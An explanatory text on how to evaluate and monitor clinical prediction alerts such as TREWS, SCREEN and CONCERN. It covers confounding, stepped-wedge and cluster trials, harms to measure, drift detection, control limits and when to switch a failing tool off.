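
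Adams and colleagues (2022) compared mortality between septic patients whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours and those whose alert nobody confirmed in that time. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* gives the results for 6,877 patients at five hospitals. After adjustment for how patients presented and how ill they were, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower with prompt confirmation (95% interval 1.7 to 5.1), a relative reduction of 18.7%.

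Measuring the alert's effect is difficult because nobody assigned patients to prompt or late confirmation. Suppose the alert does nothing. A thousand septic patients have an obvious infection and a 12% risk of death, and another thousand have a confusing illness and a 22% risk. Clinicians promptly confirm 70% of the obvious cases and 40% of the confusing ones.

| | Obvious cases | Confusing cases | Deaths | Mortality |
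|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed promptly | 700 | 400 | 172 | 15.6% |
| Not confirmed promptly | 300 | 600 | 168 | 18.7% |

A useless alert now appears to lower mortality by three percentage points. Adjusting for severity would remove the gap only if the records identified the confusing cases. Ward workload can also make a useless alert look beneficial, because a nurse with time to answer an alert also has time to notice a falling blood pressure. Adjusting for the patient's condition does not account for workload.

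The bias could also make TREWS look less beneficial than it is, if clinicians respond fastest to patients who are obviously dying. The adjusted result is reasonable evidence that prompt confirmation is associated with higher survival, but the size of any benefit remains very uncertain.

The study also has no comparison group without TREWS, a problem that better adjustment could not solve. All 6,877 patients triggered an alert that staff could see, so the study compares only fast and slow responses to those alerts. It covers only patients with sepsis, so it does not measure what happened to people who triggered false alerts. Later writers have sometimes overlooked these limits. For example, *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* (2026) calls the study a trial that showed reduced sepsis mortality.

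### Comparing patients before and after launch

The easiest comparison group is patients treated before the tool was launched. Bonnici, Gerry and colleagues (2016), in *Evaluation of the effects of implementing an electronic early warning score system*, note that most earlier studies in their field used this approach, and warn that other events at the same time may strongly distort the results. For example, a hospital that buys a sepsis tool is often also training its nurses and revising its antibiotic policy.

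The alerts can change which patients count as septic. Suppose 300 patients had sepsis in the month before launch and 45 of them died, a mortality of 15%. After launch, the alerts prompt more blood cultures and antibiotics, so another 60 mild cases count as sepsis, and 3 of those patients die. Mortality among septic patients falls to 48 in 360, or 13.3%, although the tool has saved nobody. Counting deaths among all admitted patients avoids this error.

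A comparison group helps to account for other changes that happen at the same time as the launch of an alert. *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions* describes a study of CHARTwatch, a Canadian deterioration alert, that compared general medical wards before and after launch (13,649 admissions) and also followed specialist wards that had no alerts (8,470 admissions). If deaths had fallen equally on both, the alert would probably not be the reason. *Digital innovation in healthcare* compares three English hospital trusts that introduced sepsis screening with a fourth that introduced only a new electronic record system, which helps to separate the effect of the alert from that of the new software. Both designs assume that the groups would otherwise have changed in the same way, but a specialist ward may not follow the same trend as a general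 one.

### SCREEN and the stepped-wedge design

In a stepped-wedge trial, every ward eventually gets the alert, but researchers choose the order at random. This design suits a hospital that has already decided to launch the alert. Because patients with the alert are mostly treated later in the trial than patients without it, the analysis has to correct for anything else that changed over time.

The largest such trial of a sepsis alert is SCREEN, which Arabi and colleagues (2025) ran at five Saudi hospitals from October 2019 to July 2021. The alert used a simple rule, firing when a patient had at least two of three signs within 12 hours: fast breathing, low blood pressure or an altered mental state. According to the *Statistical analysis plan for the Steppedwedge Cluster Randomized trial*, 45 wards were to switch to live alerts in nine groups of five. Before a ward switched, the software ran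 silently.

According to Critical Care Reviews, in-hospital mortality within 90 days across 60,055 admissions was 3.2% with visible alerts and 3.1% without them. After adjustment, the alerts were associated with a 15% lower risk of death (relative risk 0.85, 95% interval 0.77 to 0.93).

In a stepped-wedge trial, alerts can reduce deaths even if the benefit appears only after adjustment. For example, mortality without alerts might rise from 3% in the early months to 4% in the late ones, while alerts prevent 15% of deaths throughout.

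| | Early months | Late months | Overall mortality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without alerts | 3.0% of 8,000 patients | 4.0% of 2,000 patients | 3.2% |
| With alerts | 2.55% of 2,000 patients | 3.4% of 8,000 patients | 3.2% |

The overall rates are almost equal because the alerts were mostly in use when patients were sicker. Something similar happened in SCREEN, where Covid was present at admission in 11.8% of patients with visible alerts and 5.2% of the others, and more of the first group had weakened immune systems. The statistical model may not have corrected for these differences by the right amount, because it has to estimate how mortality would have changed on each ward without alerts, during a pandemic that affected some wards much more than others and turned a few into intensive-care units.

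The adjusted benefit, one death prevented for every 206 patients screened or about 143 deaths in total, also seems large relative to the changes in treatment. Only 4,299 of the screened patients triggered an alert, so if the benefit went to them, the alerts saved one in 30. Compared with patients whose alerts stayed hidden, only about 8 more in 100 received fluids within 12 hours and 9 more in 100 received new antibiotics during their stay. At least one in five of those extra treatments would have had to save a life to account for the whole benefit. Faster treatment and closer observation may explain part of it, but a smaller true effect is more plausible.

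Sensible Medicine's *Sepsis Screening Decreases Mortality. Well, not really* also objects that the trial counted only deaths in hospital, so a patient who went home and died a week later counted as a survivor. The article's estimate of a benefit of one life per 1,000 patients is less convincing, because it is based on the unadjusted figures, and unadjusted mortality was slightly higher with the alerts.

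*Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a protocol published in October, describes another large stepped-wedge trial, planned for several South Korean hospitals. Its authors include staff of VUNO, a medical software company.

### CONCERN and randomising whole wards

A parallel cluster-randomised trial assigns some wards to the alert and others to usual care over the same period. A pandemic during the trial would affect both groups, so the result depends less on a model of how mortality changes over time.

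CONCERN is an early-warning system that detects nurses' worry from their record-keeping. If a nurse measures a patient's vital signs every two hours when ward policy requires every six, the model treats this as a sign that something is wrong. It puts a green, yellow or red icon beside the patient's name without interrupting anyone. *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System* (Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues, 2024) randomised 74 wards and intensive-care units at four US hospitals and analysed 60,893 encounters.

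| Outcome | CONCERN | Usual care | Adjusted result (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 181 (0.55%) | 265 (0.95%) | Hazard ratio 0.64 (0.53–0.78) |
| Unplanned moves to intensive care | 505 | 377 | Hazard ratio 1.25 (1.09–1.43) |
| Average stay | 158 hours | 173 hours | Ratio 0.91 (0.90–0.93) |

A 36% lower risk of death would be an unusually large effect for a coloured icon to have, and three features of the trial may have exaggerated it.

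First, a death counted only if it was the patient's first serious event. A patient who moved unexpectedly to intensive care and died there counted as a transfer. If CONCERN led staff to move dying patients sooner, some deaths in its group would count as transfers instead. This is unlikely to explain the whole difference in deaths. At the usual-care rate, the CONCERN group would have had about 314 deaths, 133 more than it did, but the adjusted result implies only about 100 extra transfers. A count of all deaths in each group, including those after a transfer, would show how much of the difference remains.

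The researchers also excluded patients who received a do-not-resuscitate or comfort-care order before any of these events. If the icon prompted earlier conversations about dying, this exclusion would have removed more patients near death from the CONCERN group. SCREEN had a similar exclusion but applied it at admission, before an alert could influence the decision.

By chance, the usual-care group also had 12 intensive-care units and the CONCERN group had 9. The adjusted analysis accounts for time in intensive care, but the unadjusted death rates do not. NEJM Journal Watch reports a number needed to treat of 250 alongside the unadjusted rates. Applying the hazard ratio to the usual-care death rate gives a number needed to treat of about 300.

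Rossetti et al. (2025) had planned to analyse some outcomes by ward, but patients moved so often between wards with and without the icon that this was impossible, according to the supplement to *Real-time surveillance system for patient deterioration*. They instead assigned each event to the unit where the patient had spent most of that 12-hour shift. A warning on one ward could therefore affect a death that the analysis assigned to another.

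Even so, CONCERN is stronger evidence of benefit than TREWS, because the trial randomized which wards saw the icon. A hospital that adopts CONCERN should expect more demand for intensive care. Peter Liu, who reviewed the trial for other doctors, recommends increasing intensive-care capacity before adopting it.

### The Copenhagen trial and randomising each alert

Software can also randomly show or hide the alert for each patient. The two groups are then treated by the same staff in the same building and month, and differ only in whether staff saw the alert.

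When someone phones about a person who has collapsed, the dispatcher has to recognise a cardiac arrest quickly and tell the caller how to start chest compressions. In *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021) ran a randomised trial with emergency dispatchers in Copenhagen. They tested a model that analyses the call and estimates the chance of an arrest every second. When the model flagged a possible arrest, the software showed or hid the alert at random.

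The main analysis included 654 confirmed arrests from 5,242 randomised calls. Dispatchers recognised 93.1% of them with the alert and 90.5% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Recognition took 1.7 minutes on average in both groups. The model raised its alerts about 20 seconds sooner. Dispatchers still missed 22 arrests after seeing an alert.

This is often a fair description of an accurate tool that changes nothing, but the trial could not have detected the improvement of ten percentage points that it was designed to find. Dispatchers working without the alert already recognised 90.5% of the arrests in the trial, so even perfect recognition would have added only 9.5 points. The trial included only arrests that the model had detected, which were probably easier for people to recognise too. Across all calls, dispatchers recognised 77.5% of arrests. The results are compatible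 with anything from a slight loss to a gain of about seven points.

Patient-level randomisation may have shrunk the difference between the groups, because every dispatcher saw some alerts and could have learned from them to handle calls without an alert better. The same could happen on two London surgical wards in *Wearable Continuous Vital Sign Monitoring Study (WARD-AMS) to Detect Clinical Deterioration*, which plans to fit 200 patients with the same monitor and randomly switch the alerts on for half of them. The trial is also far too small to show an effect on deaths.

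### Comparing a model with a simple rule

A hospital that already has a rule-based alert needs to know whether an expensive model such as Epic's would help its patients more. Comparing SCREEN's rule with CONCERN's model cannot answer this, because the two trials had different patients, staff responses and ways of counting deaths. *Clinical Surveillance Technologies in Nonintensive Care Unit Hospital Settings* (2026), which reviews randomised trials of rule-based alerts, model-based alerts and continuous monitors, points out that the benefit may depend on the whole process, from collecting data to treating the patient, and not just on the algorithm's accuracy.

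How staff respond to alerts can easily matter more than a difference in accuracy. In SCREEN, nurses acknowledged the alerts of 73% of flagged patients. At one large US health system, staff acknowledged only 13% of the Epic model's alerts in 2023, according to *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*. If a hospital replaced a familiar rule with Epic's model and deaths fell, the new staff training might have caused the drop.

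A fairer test would run both alerts in the background and choose at random which one staff see for each patient. The hospital should set both to flag the same number of patients, or the trial will partly compare thresholds. Patients whom both alerts flag at the same moment, or whom neither flags, provide almost no information about which alert is better, so the effective sample size is the number of patients for whom the alerts differ. The hospital also has to keep records of both alerts. One hospital that adopted TREWS could not compare it with its previous system because it had no records of the old alerts.

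### What the studies varied

SCREEN, CONCERN and the Copenhagen trial each used a single alert rule or threshold, and none compared one way of confirming alerts with another.

| Study | What researchers randomised | How the groups differed |
|---|---|---|
| SCREEN | When each ward switched | Visible alert, staff training and a set procedure for responding |
| CONCERN | Wards and intensive-care units | Icon, details of the prediction and staff training |
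| Copenhagen | Individual calls | Visible alert |
| TREWS | Nothing | Whether a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours |

The Copenhagen study comes closest to isolating the effect of displaying the alert. SCREEN, CONCERN and the study of Kaiser's Advance Alert Monitor each tested several components together. A cluster-randomised trial in a Thai emergency department compared a machine-learning alert with conventional care. With the alert, 68% of septic patients received antibiotics within an hour, compared with about 60% without it. That trial does not show whether a different threshold would have worked better either. Of these studies, only TREWS examined human confirmation directly, and it was not randomised.

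### A trial that would separate the threshold from confirmation

A factorial trial tests two changes at once by combining them in every possible way. The hypothetical hospital could compare its two thresholds, and also compare sending alerts straight to a doctor with having a nurse check them first. If the nurse again dismisses 70% of false alerts and 10% of true ones, doctors would receive these calls each month:

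| | Straight to a doctor | Nurse checks first |
|---|---|---|
| Setting A | 1,150 calls, 180 about septic patients | 453 calls, 162 about septic patients |
| Setting B | 2,665 calls, 240 about septic patients | About 944 calls, 216 about septic patients |

The hospital would randomise the confirmation step by ward, because nurses cannot easily follow two procedures at once. It could randomise the threshold by patient, because settings A and B differ only for the 1,515 patients a month whose scores fall between the two thresholds. The software would raise an alert for a random half of these patients. A further group of wards with hidden alerts would show whether any of the four combinations of threshold and confirmation step is better than having no alerts.

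Sixty of those 1,515 patients have sepsis. If an alert saves 3 in 100 of them and 3% of all 1,515 would otherwise die, a trial would need over 600,000 patients, or about 35 years at this hospital, to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. Counting deaths only among septic patients would require only about 4,100 of them, or seven months at ten such hospitals. But alerts can change who gets labelled septic, so reviewers who do not know which patients triggered alerts would have to diagnose sepsis, using evidence that does not depend on whether staff ordered treatment.

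A more practical trial would measure the time from the first signs of sepsis to antibiotics, and count deaths mainly to check for harm. The nurse's check seems likely to matter more at the lower threshold, because that threshold produces more false alerts. If the hospital wants to test this, the trial would need to be larger, since detecting an interaction as large as the main effect takes about four times as many patients as detecting the main effect.

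### Harms to record

**Unnecessary treatment.** SCREEN shows why a trial should measure more than deaths. With visible alerts, the adjusted odds were 30% higher for a *Clostridioides difficile* infection (a bowel infection that antibiotics can trigger), 20% higher for starting dialysis or similar kidney treatment, and 24% higher for an emergency call for a cardiac arrest or similar crisis. But fewer patients needed drugs to raise their blood pressure, and fewer acquired drug-resistant bacteria. Taken at face value, the adjusted figures imply about 143 fewer deaths but roughly 200 more patients starting kidney treatment. Some of those patients might otherwise have died, but the avoided deaths are too few to account for all of them. A trial should also record antibiotics given to patients who turn out to have no infection.

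The Copenhagen trial could not measure this kind of harm in its main comparison, because the researchers excluded false alerts after randomisation. They separately estimated that obeying every alert would have led dispatchers to recognise 54 more cardiac arrests and send 1,519 more ambulances with lights and sirens, about 28 for each extra arrest.

In setting A, the tool misses 120 septic patients a month, and they may wait longer while staff answer alerts about others. A trial should measure how long these patients wait for antibiotics and how many of them die. The hospital has to compare wards with alerts to wards without them, because randomising individual patients would hide this harm: unflagged patients in both groups would wait for the same busy nurses. The comparison should include patients waiting for intensive care, because CONCERN increased the number of unplanned transfers.

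**Staff time.** Of the 86 trials that Han and colleagues reviewed, 52 measured how long the work took. It took significantly less time in 18 and significantly more in 13. For a sepsis alert, the total should include checks on patients without sepsis, phone calls and staff training. SCREEN produced 9,447 visible alerts. At six minutes each, they would have taken about 945 hours, or between six and seven hours for each death prevented if the adjusted result is right. Few hospitals would refuse to spend that much time, but the hours per death prevented rise quickly if the true benefit is smaller.

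## Monitoring after launch and withdrawing a failing tool

A trial tests a tool with the patients, staff and software of the trial period, and all of these can change afterwards. In April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first Covid patient, the University of Michigan paused alerts from version 1 of the Epic Sepsis Model because nurses reported getting too many. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted the alerts in Michigan's health system and three others. From three weeks before the first Covid case to three weeks after it, the number of patients in the hospitals fell by 35%, but daily alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363. The share of patients who triggered an alert rose from 9% to 21%.

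This does not prove that the model was failing, because the researchers did not measure its accuracy. Hospitals had cancelled planned surgery, so the remaining patients were sicker on average, and many of the extra alerts may have been correct. But even a correct alert can be of little use if ward staff respond as though the patient has a bacterial infection when the patient has Covid.

### What changes and which measure reveals it

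Drift is a change in patients, data or practice that makes a tool's earlier test results a poor guide to its current performance. It can be much slower than it was in 2020. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* examines a sepsis model trained on intensive-care patients from 2008–2010. Among 100 patients from 2017–2019, including 11 with sepsis, the model would miss one more case and raise seven more false alarms than its earlier performance implied. A nurse would be unlikely to notice a change of that size over nine years.

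| What changes | Example | Measure likely to reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | The hospital opens a cancer ward | Share of patients flagged, calibration |
| Coding | Staff record sepsis under a different code | Recorded cases compared with a reviewed sample |
| Laboratory methods | The laboratory reports lactate in new units | Range of input values, share missing |
| Software | The vendor updates the model or a data feed breaks | Version log, failed runs, spread of scores |
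| Staff habits | Night staff stop opening alerts | Time to confirmation, overrides by reviewer and shift |
| Treatment | Doctors start antibiotics earlier | Calibration, PPV on reviewed alerts |

Input checks give the earliest warning because they do not depend on outcomes. A normal lactate of 1 millimole per litre is about 9 milligrams per decilitre. If the laboratory switches units and nobody adjusts the tool, the tool will read a healthy patient's 9 as a sign of severe shock. A daily check of the median lactate would reveal the error long before anyone could measure a fall in accuracy.

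Monitoring only overall accuracy can also miss drift. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) reviews one study in which calibration worsened while the ranking of patients stayed fairly stable, and another in which clinically important changes in the data barely affected the overall results.

To measure PPV, clinicians can judge a random sample of alerts each month. With 100 alerts and a PPV of 16%, the margin of error is about seven percentage points. They should also read the records of some unflagged patients to look for missed cases.

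The override rate is a poor measure of whether reviewers are right, but a change in it can indicate where to look for a problem. If every reviewer starts dismissing more alerts in the same week, the tool or the patients have probably changed. If only the night shift does, the hospital should first check staffing. *Alert to Action* reports that staff at 14 Ochsner Health hospitals in the US acted on 8.7% of sepsis alerts in March 2022 and 12.2% in September, while the number of alerts per inpatient day fell. This is encouraging, but the higher rate could mean that the alerts became more accurate or that staff became more willing to act on them.

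### A working alert can look false

Suppose the hypothetical hospital launches its tool at setting A, and early treatment stops 72 of the 180 correctly flagged patients from meeting the criteria for sepsis. The tool will look worse in the records even though it works as well as before.

| Per month | Alerts hidden | Alerts live |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, recorded as sepsis | 180 | 108 |
| Flagged, recorded as no sepsis | 970 | 1,042 |
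| Not flagged, recorded as sepsis | 120 | 120 |
| Apparent PPV | 16% | 9% |
| Apparent sensitivity | 60% | 47% |

The 95% interval for sensitivity is now about 41% to 54%, so the tool fails the criterion it passed before launch. A hospital that trusted these figures would withdraw a tool that prevents 72 cases of sepsis a month. *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) describes the same bias in a tool that predicts hospital readmission. If clinicians give extra follow-up to high-risk patients, the observed PPV is too low, and the observed share of low-risk patients who stay well is too high.

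But the hospital cannot assume its tool is better than it looks, because alerts can also increase the number of patients recorded as septic.

Retraining on such records can do more harm than misreading them. For example, 500 flagged patients might each have a 6% risk of sepsis without early treatment, at a hospital whose alert threshold is 4%. Without alerts, 30 of them would develop sepsis. Early treatment prevents 12 of those cases, so the records show only 18, or 3.6%. A model retrained on these records would estimate that such patients are below the threshold and stop flagging them. They would then lose the early treatment, and the number of cases would return to 30. The next retraining would raise the estimate back to 6%, so the tool could alternate between flagging these patients and missing them.

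### Recovering the tool's true accuracy

The most direct remedy is to withhold a small random sample of alerts. If the hospital hides one alert in 20, it will have about 58 a month whose outcomes the tool has not influenced. The hospital can then estimate the PPV to within nine percentage points after a month and three after a year. It can also measure how much the alerts help by comparing patients whose alerts staff saw with patients whose alerts were hidden.

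Withholding alerts this way would lead to about 43 cases of sepsis a year that an alert would have prevented. Few ethics committees would accept that for a tool already known to work. Withholding alerts only for patients who score just above the threshold would do less harm, because fewer of them have sepsis and the hospital is least sure that they need an alert. But the hospital would learn nothing about patients with high scores.

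A second option is to judge each alert by something that treatment cannot change, such as whether the patient had signs of a serious infection when the alert fired. Reviewers could assess this using only information from before treatment. This harms nobody, but reviewers may disagree, and signs of infection do not prove that sepsis would have followed. Software can extend the method to more cases. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026) describes a system in which a language model extracts diagnoses from radiology reports and compares them with an imaging tool's predictions. According to the review, the language model's own errors then enter the monitoring, so someone has to check its labels too.

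The third approach is causal adjustment, which uses untreated patients to estimate what would have happened to the treated ones. Suppose 200 patients have similar scores, doctors treat 180 early, and 4 of the other 20 develop sepsis. If each untreated patient represents ten of the 200, about 40 would have developed sepsis without early treatment. This estimate is too low if doctors left those 20 untreated because they looked well. It is also imprecise, since one more case among the 20 would raise it to 50.

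Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, avoid the weights by following only untreated patients and checking whether the outcome rate at each predicted risk changes over time. The method is valid if doctors' treatment decisions depend only on recorded information, or if their unrecorded reasons distort the results by the same amount throughout. But when doctors trust the tool so much that they treat nearly everyone with a high score, few high-risk patients remain to follow. In the simulations, this greatly delayed detection when the risk had changed most among those patients.

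For most hospitals, reviewing a sample of alerts is the best routine measure. Causal adjustment can support it where there are enough untreated patients. Randomly withholding alerts is easiest to defend when the hospital doubts that they help at all.

### Setting control limits

A control limit is the value of a measure beyond which the hospital investigates. It is often set at three standard deviations from the average of a stable period. The figures from the 24 hospitals show how much the choice of measure matters. In the eight weeks before the first Covid case, the hospitals averaged 921 alerts a day, with a standard deviation of 42 between weeks, so the upper limit would be about 1,047. Alerts did not pass this limit until three weeks after the first case.

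The share of patients flagged averaged 9.0% in the same eight weeks, with an upper limit of 10.3%. It passed that limit one week after the first case, when it reached 10.6%. The alert count took longer to show the change because the number of patients was falling, which hid the rise in alerts per patient. A single hospital's figures would fluctuate more than the combined figures for 24, so its limits would have to be wider.

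Limits like these are good at catching sudden changes, but a cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart is better at catching small, lasting ones because it adds up deviations over time. Suppose sensitivity should be 60% and the hospital wants to detect a fall to 50%. Each month, the hospital adds 55 minus the observed percentage to a running total, which never goes below zero. The total stays near zero while sensitivity is 60%, because an average month subtracts five points, but it rises by an average of five points a month if sensitivity falls to 50%. The hospital investigates when the total passes a preset limit.

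Feng, Gossmann and colleagues applied a more elaborate CUSUM chart to a model that predicts nausea and vomiting after surgery. The chart raised an alarm about a fixed version of the model during the Covid pandemic, while a continually retrained version stayed well calibrated. In their simulations, retraining also delayed alarms. After a large change, the median alarm came 80 observations later with retraining than without it, because detecting the problem took far less data than repairing it. A hospital that lets its vendor retrain the model automatically may therefore need more frequent checks.

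### Few cases mean slow detection or many false alarms

A tighter limit catches a failing tool sooner but causes more false alarms about a good one. The table is for a hospital that checks sensitivity once a month and a tool whose true sensitivity falls from 60% to 50%. The standard deviation of measured sensitivity is 2.8 percentage points with 300 septic patients a month and 8.9 with 30.

| Lower limit | Septic patients per month | Average time between false alarms | Average time to detect the fall |
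|---|---|---|---|
| 1 standard deviation below 60% | 300 | 6 months | 1 month |
| 2 standard deviations below | 300 | 3 years | 1 month |
| 3 standard deviations below | 300 | Over 60 years | 1.4 months |
| 1 standard deviation below | 30 | 6 months | 1.7 months |
| 2 standard deviations below | 30 | 4 years | 5.5 months |
| 3 standard deviations below | 30 | Over 90 years | 4 years |

The large hospital can use the strictest rule with almost no added delay in detecting a failing tool. At the small hospital, the same rule would leave a failing tool in use for about four years, so a threshold of two standard deviations is better. An alarm there should prompt a review of records rather than withdrawal of the tool, because it may be false. Pooling results with other hospitals would speed up detection but make a fault in the small hospital's own data feed harder to see.

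Watching more measures also produces more false alarms. If a hospital tracks 20 independent measures and each has a 2.5% chance of a false alarm in a given month, the chance of at least one false alarm that month is about 40%. The hospital should keep tight limits for the few measures that could lead to withdrawal and use the rest to investigate causes.

How often to check each measure depends on how quickly its data accumulate. Software can check inputs and failed runs every hour. The hospital can check alert volume and time to confirmation every week and reviewed PPV every month. It can redraw its calibration curve each time it has collected enough new cases.

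### Switching the tool off

The hospital should fix its triggers for withdrawal before launch, for the same reason that it sets pass criteria before validation. Those for the hypothetical hospital might be:

| Trigger | Response |
|---|---|
| More than 5% of scores in an hour use missing or impossible inputs | Switch alerts off until someone repairs the data feed |
| Share of patients flagged is outside its limits for a week | Review 100 alerts within three days |
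| PPV on reviewed alerts is below 10% for two months running | Return the tool to silent mode |
| Median time to confirmation is over an hour for a week | Add staff or raise the threshold |
| An alert, or a missing one, contributes to serious harm | Switch alerts off if other patients could be at risk, and investigate |

The PPV trigger uses reviewed alerts because the recorded PPV in setting A falls to 9% when the tool is working well.

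The senior nurse or doctor on duty should be able to switch the alerts off at any hour without committee approval. Compliance guidance for hospitals in *The EU AI Act* advises that the people who oversee a high-risk system have both the authority and the technical means to turn it off. The decision to switch the tool back on can wait for a committee, which should include people who did not choose the tool. *Guidelines and quality criteria for artificial intelligence-based prediction models in healthcare* recommends periodic audits by an independent third party.

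Withdrawal can be partial. Liu and Liu propose withholding, downgrading or suspending a system's actions when the conditions that justified them no longer hold. Wu and colleagues propose automating this with a "circuit breaker" that reduces what the software may do on its own. For example, a sepsis tool that prepares antibiotic orders could go back to only sending alerts while the hospital investigates.

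After a full withdrawal, the tool should usually keep running with its alerts hidden. Hidden alerts cannot prevent sepsis, so the records become a fair test of the tool again. If the apparent PPV rises from 9% to 16% in the following month, the hospital has learned that the tool was working. But in this example, a month without visible alerts also means 72 preventable cases of sepsis, so reviewers should examine the alerts before withdrawing the tool unless the fault is obvious. The hospital should also set a date by which it will either relaunch the tool or retire it.

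Staff need to know immediately that the alerts are off, because otherwise they may take the lack of alerts to mean that no patient is septic. They also need a fallback. For sepsis, this could be a simple rule based on vital signs, like the one in SCREEN, with more frequent checks on high-risk patients. Triage nurses can assign urgency levels themselves, and bed planners can return to a rolling average. The hospital should rehearse the switch every year, since nurses who joined after the launch may never have worked without the tool.

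### Testing again after a change

An update that improves a tool overall can still make it worse for some patients. *Who Gets Re-ranked When a Clinical Model Gains New Data?* (2026) compares ordinary retraining with an update that adds laboratory results to a model. When each version flagged the top 20% of emergency visits, the one with laboratory results caught more of the patients who needed admission. But among those without laboratory tests, it caught only 4.2%, compared with 18.8% after ordinary retraining. For each of these patients it stopped flagging, it flagged about three more patients with tests. Because overall sensitivity would have risen, finding the loss would have required checking patients without tests separately.

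A new model version needs local validation and another silent trial. A new threshold needs fresh estimates of sensitivity and workload, which the hospital can calculate from past scores if it has logged them. If the hospital changes who confirms the alerts or what they see, the reviewers' accuracy may change even if the model's does not, so the hospital should repeat its tests with planted errors. *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics* recommends a rollback plan. In practice, this means keeping the previous version ready to run, which a hospital may have to negotiate with the vendor before signing the contract.

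### How many hospitals do this

*A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* cites a national sample in which 58.1% of US hospitals monitored their AI tools after implementation in 2024, most of them without continuous drift detection. Vendors often provide little help with monitoring. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, cite a review in which only 9% of AI health tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after launch. In the UK, *Translating Real-World Safety and Implementation Gaps* retrospectively applied a readiness checklist to two AI deployments. When the tools went live or began their pilots, monitoring and stop rules were among the least complete items, and data governance and procurement were more complete.

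Yesil (2026), in *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight*, summarises a review of 12 studies of clinical AI. Nearly all the projects involved doctors in development and testing, but none reported a formal mechanism for clinicians to keep overseeing the tool after launch. The title overstates this finding, because a paper about building and launching a tool may not describe later oversight even where it exists. The review therefore shows a gap in reporting and only suggests one in practice.

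The review by El Arab and colleagues has a similar limitation. They searched for studies published up to February 2026 and included 18 of 1,214 records, but they did not systematically search vendor documents or hospitals' own reports, which may contain much of the evidence on monitoring. Only a few of the 18 studies monitored a tool in live use, mostly in radiology and in high-income countries. In some of these, monitoring led to repairs. One team changed the rules that routed images to its software and replaced a model, and another investigated the causes of missed findings and compared software versions. The review found little direct evidence on how hospitals retire models and almost no trials of monitoring systems, so it remains unknown whether patients are safer in hospitals that monitor their tools closely.
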